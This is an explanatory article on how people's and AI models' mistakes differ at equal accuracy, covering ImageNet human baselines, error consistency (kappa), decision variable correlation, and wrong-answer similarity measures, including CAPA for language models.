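# How the mistakes of people and AI models differ when their accuracy is equal

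## Equal accuracy and different mistakes

People and AI models now do many of the same tasks, such as labeling photographs, transcribing speech, translating documents, answering examination questions and reading medical scans. The usual way to compare them is to give both the same set of items and measure their accuracy. An *item* is one test case, such as an image, a question or a sentence, and *accuracy* is the share of items answered correctly. Equal accuracy, which people commonly describe as the model reaching human level, means only that the person and the model made the same number of errors on that set. The errors themselves can have very little in common.

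Take a test of 100 items on which a person and a model each make 10 errors. Accuracy is 90% for both. The 10 items that the person fails may be exactly the 10 that the model fails, or the two may share five of them, or one, or none:

| Errors in common | Only the person wrong | Only the model wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

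The number of shared errors matters a lot to anyone who wants to use the model to check the person, or the reverse. If they share all 10 errors, a second opinion never helps. If they share none, then on every item at least one of them is right, though someone still has to work out which one. Unrelated errors would usually overlap on about one item, because a model that fails one item in ten will by chance fail about one of the ten that the person fails. Five shared errors would suggest that some items are hard for both.

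Simply counting how often the two agree is a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes, because even with no error in common they are both right on 80 items. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two systems with 95% accuracy will be both right or both wrong on at least 90% of items, even if their errors never coincide. Researchers therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

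An *error profile* describes which items a system gets wrong, what it answers instead, how harmful those errors are and how regularly they recur. A person and a model can have the same accuracy and still differ in any of these respects.

Suppose they do fail the same 10 photographs. On a picture of a husky the person may answer "malamute", a similar sled dog, and the model "snowplow". A scorer marks both wrong, yet the person's answer would still serve a driver who only needed to know that there was a dog in the road. Harm depends on the use in this way quite generally. One translator leaves an article out of ten sentences, and another leaves the word "not" out of ten dosage instructions. If the scorer counts faulty sentences, the two are equally accurate. (Some evaluators attach severity weights to errors for this reason.)

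Regular errors are easier to plan around because users can foresee them. If all ten errors fall on questions with a double negative, a user can learn to send those questions elsewhere. Ten errors with no visible pattern are harder to guard against, since any answer might be wrong. Errors are even harder to foresee under *distribution shift*, when the data a model is tested or used on differs from its training data. This happens, for example, when a vision model trained on clear photographs is used with a fogged camera lens. People probably do worse on foggy pictures too, but even if they match the model's accuracy on clear pictures, the two may not get worse by the same amount.

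### The ImageNet contest and the 5% human

The annual ImageNet competition did much to establish the habit of treating an equal average as human-level performance. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million images that crowdworkers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. The competition began in 2010 and used about 1.2 million of those images in 1,000 categories. An entry could offer five categories for each image, and the organisers counted an error only if none matched the official label. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track.

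Error fell most sharply in 2012 with AlexNet, a deep neural network, which is a program built from many layers of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best entry, which used a different method (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*).

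*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the challenge's organisers measured the human error rate. They built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked an annotator to pick five categories. Each image took about a minute, though some breeds of dog took several. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had overlooked the correct category in the list.

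So the human level of about 5% was the score of one well-practised person. If the organisers had used the second annotator's score as their standard, a model would have reached it by 2013, when the winning entry had an error rate of 11.7%.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and announced in its subtitle that it had surpassed human-level performance. Its lead over the human estimate was 0.16 of a percentage point, but that estimate rests on 1,500 images and so has a margin of error of about one point either way. He and colleagues cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. The number has stayed in use longer than the caveat, and *Introduction to Computer Vision*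 still gives about 5% as the error rate of a trained human and mentions the label "super-human" for models that beat it.

Russakovsky and colleagues also published the counts behind the averages. The first annotator and GoogLeNet got the same 1,352 of the 1,500 images right and the same 30 wrong. The person alone got another 46 wrong, and the model alone got another 72 wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about five, so 30 is far more than chance would explain. Still, each got most of the other's failed images right. The person made 28 errors in telling apart closely related breeds or species, while the model made only 7. The model made 22 errors on very small or thin objects, and the person made none.

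Some of the 30 shared failures may be correct answers scored against wrong labels. When a person and a model both correctly identify a mislabeled object, both are marked wrong, and their errors look more alike than they are. Russakovsky and colleagues found about five wrong labels among their 1,500 images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reviewed ImageNet's validation set, a separate batch of images, and revised the category definitions as they went. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the images deserved more than one label. The two estimates use different images and standards, but they differ so much that a gap of about one percentage point between human and model error on ImageNet is hard to interpret.

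Later comparisons gave credit for any label that fits the image. Shankar and colleagues (2020) scored people and models this way in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rescored their best human labeller against a corrected answer key. That person's accuracy was 97.4% overall, with 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on animals and other organisms. Two newer models beat the person's overall score, but the person stayed slightly ahead on objects, which make up 590 of the 1,000 categories.

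### Predicting single trials

In 1964 David Green, who studied hearing, called for a "molecular psychophysics". Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli, such as sounds and lights, relate to what people perceive. In a typical hearing experiment, a listener hears many bursts of noise, some with a faint tone in them, and says each time whether the tone was there. The experimenter then pools the trials into a percentage correct. Green thought this average hid too much. According to *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), he argued that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models of perception once those models became more advanced.

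His programme could work only if a listener's answers depend on the particular burst of noise, because answers that are mostly luck can't be predicted trial by trial. In *Binaural detection with reproducible narrow-band maskers*, Isabelle and Colburn (1995) asked five listeners to detect a 500-hertz tone against a fixed set of 30 noise samples. Each listener's answers were largely consistent from one presentation of a sample to the next and depended strongly on which sample was playing.

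Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this idea to people and vision models. They reason that two systems that solve a task in the same way should fail on the same items, so different failures are evidence of different methods. Matching human responses image by image is therefore, as Wichmann and Geirhos put it, a much stricter requirement than matching human accuracy. It still does not prove that a model uses the same method as people. Two sorting programs, for example, can follow different procedures and always produce the same sorted list.

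Error consistency is also noisier to measure, since a handful of images can change the result. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives margins of error for earlier comparisons. The general difference between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between vision models were too small to count as established.

### Are AI errors more scattered than human ones?

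In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that what sets AI errors apart is how odd they are, rather than how often they happen or how severe they are. This broad claim concerns regularity, the fourth part of the error profile. It is mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text.

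Schneier and Sanders say that human mistakes tend to come at the edges of what a person knows. The mistakes cluster by topic, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They become more frequent when the person is tired or distracted. They also often come with signs of ignorance, because someone who is bad at calculus is likely to answer "I don't know" to a question about it. Schneier and Sanders say that language models' errors don't cluster by topic, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats. They add that a model is just as confident when it is badly wrong as when it is right.

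If Schneier and Sanders are right, many existing safeguards need rethinking. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation and casinos rotate their dealers because long experience has shown how people go wrong. Safeguards built on that experience would catch fewer errors from a system that fails in unfamiliar ways. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the models' odd behavior is more human than it seems. For example, small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, but pollsters know that they can change people's answers too.

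The essay's two main claims rest on examples and need separate tests. To test whether errors cluster, one can sort the errors of models and of people by topic and check whether they cluster more than expected by chance. To test whether errors come without warning, one can compare a system's confidence when it is wrong with its confidence when it is right. A model could easily show one pattern without the other.

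In image recognition, at least, the claim that AI mistakes don't cluster looks doubtful. Kaiming He and colleagues found that their system's 4.94% error was spread very unevenly across categories. The system made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it failed on 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. A user with that list could have foreseen many of the failures. However, an image classifier from 2015 is very different from a chatbot, and settling the question for language models would require a similar count of their errors by topic.

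## Measuring whether people and models fail on the same items

Sorting errors by category can show where a system is weak, but to find out whether people fail on the same pictures, a researcher has to give a person and a model the same items and compare their results one item at a time. The usual measure is *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is based on kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients. To calculate error consistency, a researcher marks each answer right or wrong and computes kappa on those marks. The method therefore works for a yes/no question as well as for a choice among 1,000 categories.

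### From shared errors to kappa

In the earlier example, a person and a model each make 10 errors on 100 items. If they are both wrong on five of the same items, they are both right on 85. Their *observed agreement*, the share of items on which they are both right or both wrong, is therefore 0.90.

Some of that agreement would occur even if their errors were unrelated. Call the person's accuracy p1 and the model's p2. With unrelated errors, both would be right on a share p1p2 of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

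chance agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

When both accuracies are 0.9, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
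| 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

Kappa can fall as low as −1, but only if both systems are right exactly half the time and never on the same item. If both are 90% accurate, they can differ on at most 20 of 100 items, so kappa can't fall below −0.11. On an easy test, two systems that never share an error therefore have a kappa close to that of two systems whose errors are unrelated. This makes it hard to use kappa to find a model that doesn't share a person's errors.

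The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading, because the measure also counts shared right answers. Geirhos and colleagues kept it because people and models are mostly right, which makes the few errors the most informative trials. When accuracy is fixed, shared errors and shared right answers always rise together. With five errors in common, the pair has four more shared errors than chance predicts (5 instead of 1) and four more shared right answers (85 instead of 81). Those 8 extra agreements, out of the 18 possible beyond chance, give an error consistency of 0.44.

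The same formula can be applied to the 2014 ImageNet counts. The well-practised annotator and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of 1,500 images and both wrong on 30, so they agreed on 92.1% of the images. Chance agreement is 88.8%, which makes kappa only about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means their errors were unrelated and 1 means they failed on exactly the same images.

Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, calculates chance agreement from the average of the two accuracies instead of each one separately. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, considered both methods when designing a similarity measure for language models. They kept Cohen's because a given amount of agreement is more surprising between systems of very different accuracy. Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time and agree on 60% of items, barely above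 the 58% expected by chance. If one is instead right 90% of the time and the other 50%, the agreement expected by chance is only 50%, and 60% is the maximum possible. At 60% agreement, Cohen's kappa is 0.05 for the evenly matched pair and 0.20 for the unequal one, while Scott's pi is 0.05 for both.

### Reading kappa as copying

Kappa values between 0 and 1, such as 0.44, are harder to interpret than 0 or 1 themselves. Klein and colleagues interpret them by imagining that the model copies the person's result on a random fraction c of the items and answers the rest independently, with the same accuracy as the person. The two always agree on the copied items and agree as often as chance predicts on the rest, so observed agreement is c + (1 − c) × chance agreement. Putting this into the formula for kappa gives c, which means that kappa is the copying rate when accuracies are equal. A pair with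 five shared errors in ten agrees as often as if the model had copied the person on 44% of the items.

Overlap between a model's errors and people's errors doesn't imply that the model copies people, because a shared habit, or items that are hard for everyone, would produce the same overlap.

If the accuracies differ, kappa equals the copying rate multiplied by 2q(1 − q) / (1 − chance agreement), where q is the accuracy of the person the model copies. This factor is 0.53 for a person with 90% accuracy and a model with 70%, so a model that copied half of the person's results would get a kappa of only 0.26. The factor equals 1 whenever the person is right on half the items, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend test sets on which people give as many wrong answers as right ones. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but the model's accuracy still limits how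 high it can go. A model that is right 90% of the time can't copy more than 20% of the results of a person who is wrong half the time, because copying more would bring its accuracy below 90%.

### What similar errors show about strategy

Geirhos and colleagues argue that systems using a similar strategy must make similar errors, but that systems can also make similar errors while using different strategies, as the two sorting programs showed. Kappa is therefore better at ruling out a shared strategy than at establishing one.

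A low kappa between a model and a person is good evidence of different strategies only where people's errors clearly resemble each other's. This is because some errors don't depend on the item. Suppose two people see pictures in exactly the same way and never misjudge one, but each presses the wrong key on one trial in twenty. Their slips would be unrelated, so their kappa would be near zero. In vision experiments, researchers often flash each picture for only a fifth of a second, which makes people misjudge some of the pictures. With longer viewing, people make fewer mistakes, and Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, expect most of the remaining ones to be lapses of attention and slips of the hand.

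Kappa can also be too high for uninteresting reasons. If everyone sees the items in the same order and tires towards the end, their errors will coincide whatever the pictures show, so experimenters shuffle the order for each person. Wrong labels can also raise kappa. If the ImageNet sample's five or so wrong labels were all among the 30 shared failures, correcting them would lower kappa from 0.30 to 0.26.

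### Unequal accuracies limit kappa

Kappa still depends on accuracy, even though it subtracts chance agreement. Two systems can agree on at most 1 − |p1 − p2| of the items, because the more accurate one must be right on some items that the other gets wrong. The next table gives the resulting limits for a person with 90% accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Chance agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
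|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.660 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.740 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.820 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.860 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.892 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 |

The rows above 90% matter more as models become more accurate than people. A model with 99% accuracy fails one item in 100, and even if the person fails that item too, kappa is only 0.17. If only the person makes errors, the two agree on exactly the items the person gets right. Chance predicts the same rate of agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the person's accuracy. If neither makes an error, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. Klein and colleagues prove these results and conclude that kappa is easy to interpret only when the two accuracies are close.

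Researchers have often computed kappa when accuracies were far apart. In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and counted an answer as right if it named the shape. The ten people were right on 62% to 86% of the pictures, and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, was right on 18%. Average kappa was 0.33 between pairs of people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, about a fifth as high. But a system with 18% accuracy could have averaged at most about 0.12 with these ten people, so ResNet-50 reached more than half of the maximum. The limit was lower for line drawings, where people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 got 14%, which caps kappa with a typical person at about 0.05.

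ResNet-50 is still not a good model of human vision. It scores 18% where people average 78%, which is a large difference in behavior. The low kappa adds much less to that evidence than it seems to.

### Comparing scores instead of answers

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) make this objection in general form in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They show that if two accuracies differ by d, kappa can't exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). A difference of 10 percentage points gives a limit of 0.80, and a difference of 50 points gives 0.20. Kappa can reach these limits only when the two accuracies lie equally far above and below 50%. They argue that unequal accuracy at least partly explains the low kappa between people and models in the 2020 experiments. The same effect might explain why models trained on more data later scored as more human-like,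 since those models were also more accurate on distorted pictures.

Their alternative, *decision variable correlation*, comes from signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make simple judgments. In this theory, someone sorting photographs into cats and dogs first forms an impression of how catlike each picture is. The theory treats this impression as a number, called the decision variable, and the person answers "cat" when it passes some cutoff. Two observers could rank all the photographs in the same order and still make different errors because one has a higher cutoff for answering "cat". Kappa would mix this difference in cutoffs with any difference in ranking. Decision variable correlation ignores the cutoffs and measures only how closely the two observers' decision variables rise and fall together from picture to picture.

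Researchers can't observe these numbers directly, but *Modeling second-order boundary perception* describes one way to estimate their correlation from the choices alone. The researcher assumes that both observers' numbers follow a normal distribution, counts how often the observers' choices agree within each category, and finds the correlation most likely to have produced those counts. The method needs many trials at a difficulty where people are often unsure, and it works only for choices between two options.

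Qian and colleagues instead computed scores from activity inside the brain and the networks. They used recordings from two macaque monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images in eight categories, with 100 neurons per monkey from two visual areas of the brain. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the weighted sum of neural activity that best separated the two and used it to score every image. They did the same with the activity in a late layer of each network and then correlated the scores. Noise in the recordings makes any correlation look weaker than it is, so they split each monkey's neurons into two halves, measured how well the halves agreed, and scaled the correlation up accordingly.

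The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. The gap therefore remains when accuracy is accounted for, though it is less extreme than in the experiment with conflicting shapes and textures. In that experiment, kappa between people and ResNet-50 was about a fifth of kappa between people, while here the correlation between networks and monkeys was about half the correlation between the monkeys. This comparison is rough because the species, images and measures all differ. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to resemble the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and resemblance.

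In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks agree with each other even more than people agree with each other. Their networks classified images into 1,000 fine categories, but the test used 16 broad ones, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities over the fine categories within each broad one. Qian and colleagues found that on line drawings this conversion strongly biased the networks toward certain answers. Two networks that both tend to answer "clock" will both be right on clocks and both wrong on many other things, which raises their kappa. When Qian and colleagues instead used a conversion trained on the networks' internal activity, accuracy rose and kappa between networks fell considerably.

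Decision variable correlation has its own limits. Qian and colleagues had data from only two monkeys, and they warn against assuming that the results carry over to people. The method also needs access to a system's internals, which is rare for human brains and for commercial models. And it deliberately ignores differences in where systems set their cutoffs, which matter to users. If a radiologist and a model rank scans identically but the model has a stricter cutoff for reporting a tumor, their correlation is perfect, yet the model misses tumors that the radiologist catches. The correlation is the better measure for questions about strategy, but kappa and the plain counts behind it are more useful to someone who wants the model to catch the radiologist's errors, because they are based on the errors themselves.

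### How many items a comparison needs

In the 100-item example, one fewer shared error would lower kappa from 0.44 to 0.33, and one more would raise it to 0.56. Luck in choosing the items could easily change the count by one. Yet several prominent studies reported kappa without a margin of error.

Klein and colleagues show how to compute a confidence interval for kappa by bootstrapping. Given results on 400 items, a computer draws 400 items at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa, doing this thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many items.

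Kappa is even harder to estimate when accuracy is very high, because there are few errors to compare. In some of the random draws, one of the systems makes no errors. Each such draw gives a kappa of zero, which pulls the estimate below the true value. For the ImageNet annotator and GoogLeNet, the kappa of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 by a standard formula, even with 1,500 images.

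As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also advise that people should be right half the time, but 75% is a practical compromise, as people who fail half the items may lose motivation. Their significance test simulates pairs of systems with unrelated errors and counts how often the simulated kappa is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

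Klein's team then reanalyzed model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos, Narayanappa and other researchers published in 2021. It compares 52 vision models with people on 17 kinds of altered pictures, usually with four to six people for each kind. The benchmark averages kappa over people, then over levels of distortion, then over kinds of distortion. Klein's team repeated this calculation 10,000 times on resampled data. People still agreed more with each other than any model did with people, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. The ranking's average correlation with the resampled rankings was still 0.88 (Kendall's tau), which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. A model near the top very probably errs more like people than one near the bottom, but a difference of a few places is little evidence of this.

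Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behavior, has the same weakness. It does not store models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model, using a plausible guess at each model's accuracy. One model was clearly first in error consistency with people, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

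### People as the yardstick

A model shouldn't be expected to reach a kappa of 1 with people, because people don't fully agree with each other or even with themselves. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, observers made 50 two-way choices and then, without a break, made the same 50 again in a different order. The share of repeated trials on which a person gives the same answer limits how well any model can predict that person. If someone repeats 75% of their answers, the best possible model will match between 75% and 85% of them, depending on how the person's uncertainty is spread across items. The limit is 75% if they are certain about half the items and guess on the rest. If they are equally unsure about every item, a model that always gives their more likely answer can reach 85%.

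Agreement between people also changes with the items. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's raw agreement with a person means little unless we know how much two people agree on the same pictures. When an image is so degraded that everyone is guessing, people's errors have little in common, and no model could agree with them much. People did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 distortion conditions the team examined. The team therefore left out the most extreme distortions and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. On this scale, a model with a kappa of 0.2 does well if people reach 0.25 and badly if they reach 0.5. The team also compared models on pictures of similar difficulty for people, because a model that errs like people on mildly distorted pictures may not on severely distorted ones.

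In theory, however, a model could agree with people more than they agree with each other on average, by being more typical than the average person. Suppose two people each fail 10 of 100 items and share five errors, which gives them a kappa of 0.44. A model that fails only the five shared items has a kappa of 0.64 with each of them, because it makes the errors they share and none of their individual ones. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest average kappa any set of right and wrong answers could achieve with the people in model-vs-human was 0.67, at an accuracy of 67%, compared with the people's average of 0.43 with each other. The best model in their tests, which saw filtered images, reached 0.38. The previous record was 0.31.

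A greater problem with this yardstick is that people usually have similar accuracies, so kappa can be higher between two people than between a person and a much better or worse model. Klein and colleagues note that this alone should lead one to expect higher values between people. Dividing a model's kappa by the human figure does not correct for it. On model-vs-human, a model's kappa with people must also fall towards zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Wolff and colleagues think the conflict between high accuracy and agreement with people is more than arithmetic, since a machine that outperforms people probably uses information that people don't. The fairest comparison is with a model whose accuracy is close to human on the items in question.

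Some recent models are more accurate than people and still err much as people do. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on recognising objects from black silhouettes and compared their answers with the published answers of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa with people at least as high as people's kappa with each other. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human value. Accuracy was a weak guide to human-like errors, since the more accurate model had the lower kappa in 37% of pairs. But the test had only 80 images, far below the recommended 1,000, and an interval from 80 items is about twice as wide as one from 400. This makes it hard to tell a model that matches the human kappa from one that reaches four fifths of it.

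## Measuring whether they give the same wrong answers

Error consistency depends only on which items two systems get right and wrong, not on what they answer when they are wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of nearly equal accuracy, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. Suppose both models and a person misclassify the same ten photographs of bears, which the person calls cats, and all three get everything else right. The person's kappa with each model is then 1, although only the first model gives the same wrong answers as the person.

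Xu's team proposes two measures of how similar the wrong answers of people and models are. *Misclassification agreement* compares wrong answers item by item, and *class-level error similarity* compares the categories that each system tends to confuse.

### Comparing answers on shared errors

To calculate misclassification agreement, a researcher takes the items that both systems got wrong and counts how often each pair of answers occurred. Here are invented counts for 20 photographs of bears and elephants that a person and a model both failed:

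| | Model: cat | Model: dog | Model: book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: cat | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Person: dog | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Person: book | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

They gave the same wrong answer on 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement follows from how often each of them used each answer: 0.5 × 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 × 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 × 0.2 for "book", which adds up to 0.39. The rest is Cohen's formula again, applied to answers instead of right and wrong marks:

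misclassification agreement = (0.75 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.59.

Misclassification agreement covers only the items that both systems get wrong. Two systems could make 100 errors each, overlap on only three items, and still score 1 by giving the same wrong answer as each other on those three. The measure is therefore best read alongside kappa, and the two can differ a lot. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues found that people shown low-contrast pictures agreed strongly on which ones they got wrong but hardly at all on the wrong answer. Milder distortions more often produced what they call a false lead, a specific wrong answer that several people gave.

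The chance correction can also remove agreement a user would care about. In the example with ten bears, the person and the first model answer "cat" every time. Observed agreement and chance agreement are therefore both 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. The measure works only on a test that produces several kinds of error.

### Comparing patterns of confusion

For class-level error similarity, the researcher makes a separate table for each system, showing how often it mistook each true category for each other category. Here the person and the two models each make 20 errors:

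| True category | Answer | Person | "Cat" model | "Book" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | cat | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Bear | dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bear | book | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Truck | car | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Within each true category, the researcher turns the counts into shares and compares two systems' shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This takes the midpoint of the two sets of shares and measures how far each set lies from it. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap. Each category then gets a weight w, its share of all the errors the two systems made, and

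class-level error similarity = 1 / (1 + sum of w × divergence).

For trucks, all the divergences are 0. For bears, the divergence from the person is 0.11 for the "cat" model and 1 for the "book" model. Since bears account for half the errors, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.67. The lowest possible score is 0.5. (The paper's main text uses raw error counts as weights, which would make the score fall as a test gets longer. Its appendix uses shares, as here.)

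The person and the model can have seen different photographs, because this calculation doesn't match their answers picture by picture. A table of confusions from an old study is enough, even if the individual answers are lost. The two sets of pictures should still be similar. If the person saw adult bears and the model saw cubs, some of the difference between their errors would come from the pictures.

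Xu and colleagues used the class-level measure to compare people's errors on pictures distorted in different ways. How hard the pictures were for people mattered much more than the type of distortion. For example, people's confusions on blurred pictures could resemble those on equally difficult noisy pictures more than those on pictures with more or less blur.

A high class-level score doesn't mean that two systems get the same items wrong. A person and a model may both mistake bears for cats but get entirely different bears wrong, in which case each could catch the other's errors. The measure also compares each category separately, so a person who mostly misclassifies bears and a model that mostly misclassifies trucks can still get a perfect score.

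Neither measure accounts for a cat being more like a bear than a book is. If the person had answered "dog" for all ten bears, both measures would rate the "cat" model and the "book" model as equally unlike the person. Ranking those two mistakes requires severity weights.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) tested models on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. It compared a ResNet, which gradually combines information from small patches of a picture, with Vision Transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the start. The transformers were closer to people in kappa and in how their errors were divided among the 16 true categories. But the ResNet was closer across the full set of 240 possible confusions, such as answering "truck" for a car.

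### When errors are few

These measures need many errors, but accurate systems make few. On a set of about 1,000 ordinary color photographs, the systems that Xu and colleagues compared averaged 98.1% accuracy, or about 19 errors each. Two such systems with a kappa of 0.5 would share about ten errors, and their misclassification agreement would be calculated from only those ten. On this set, the ranking of system pairs by misclassification agreement was almost uncorrelated with their ranking by error consistency (a correlation of 0.01). On the 13 sets of altered pictures, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.73. Xu and colleagues suggest that the very high accuracy on the color photographs explains the difference.

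Class-level error similarity has a different problem, which is that systems look alike when they make few errors. Before calculating shares, Xu's team adds half an error to every cell of the table, so that an empty cell isn't taken to mean that a system never makes that mistake. (The example above leaves this step out.) With 16 categories, this adds eight imaginary errors to each row. If one model calls a single bear a cat and another calls a single bear a book, the divergence between them is only 0.04. It rises to 0.45 if each model makes its mistake ten times, and to 0.89 if each makes it 100 times.

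### Using a language model's probabilities

Multiple-choice questions need a different approach to chance. Option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next, so a table of confusions between A, B, C and D would be meaningless. For such questions, Goel and colleagues proposed *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA uses the probability that a language model assigns to each option. It has the same formula as kappa but defines observed agreement and chance agreement differently.

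To find observed agreement, the researcher multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages over all questions. This is how often the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For chance agreement, let p1 and p2 be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n the number of options:

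chance agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) × average of 1/(n − 1).

The last factor assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

CAPA differs from kappa even when the models are certain of every answer. Take two models that each make 10 errors on 100 questions with four options:

| Shared errors | Same wrong answer | Kappa | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
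| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

CAPA combines in one number whether the models fail the same items and whether they then give the same answer. Quite different pairs can get the same score, as the middle rows show. When there are only two options, there is just one possible wrong answer, and CAPA equals kappa for models that are certain.

A model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options is nearly the same as one that splits it 49 to 51, but a measure based on their final choices counts them as disagreeing. Using probabilities avoids this, but it also makes CAPA depend on confidence. For example, suppose a model always puts 70% on its top choice of four options and 10% on each of the others, and its top choice is right 70% of the time. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is only 0.26. If it put all its probability on its top choice, the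 score would be 1. A person normally gives a single answer, so to compare a person with a model, a researcher can assign probability 1 to the option the person chose and 0 to the rest.

### Do abler models make more similar errors?

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, using published answers from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard test in 14 subjects with up to ten options per question, and from 23 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer because one model may have been trained from the other.

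Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests and in all 14 subjects. Harder questions don't seem to explain this, since CAPA was about the same at most levels of difficulty and only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training on examples of instructions and good responses. For instance, CAPA between one version of Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after. Some of that increase could come from overconfidence, which the researchers found in instruction-tuned models. But the general trend also appeared when they used only the models' chosen answers, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

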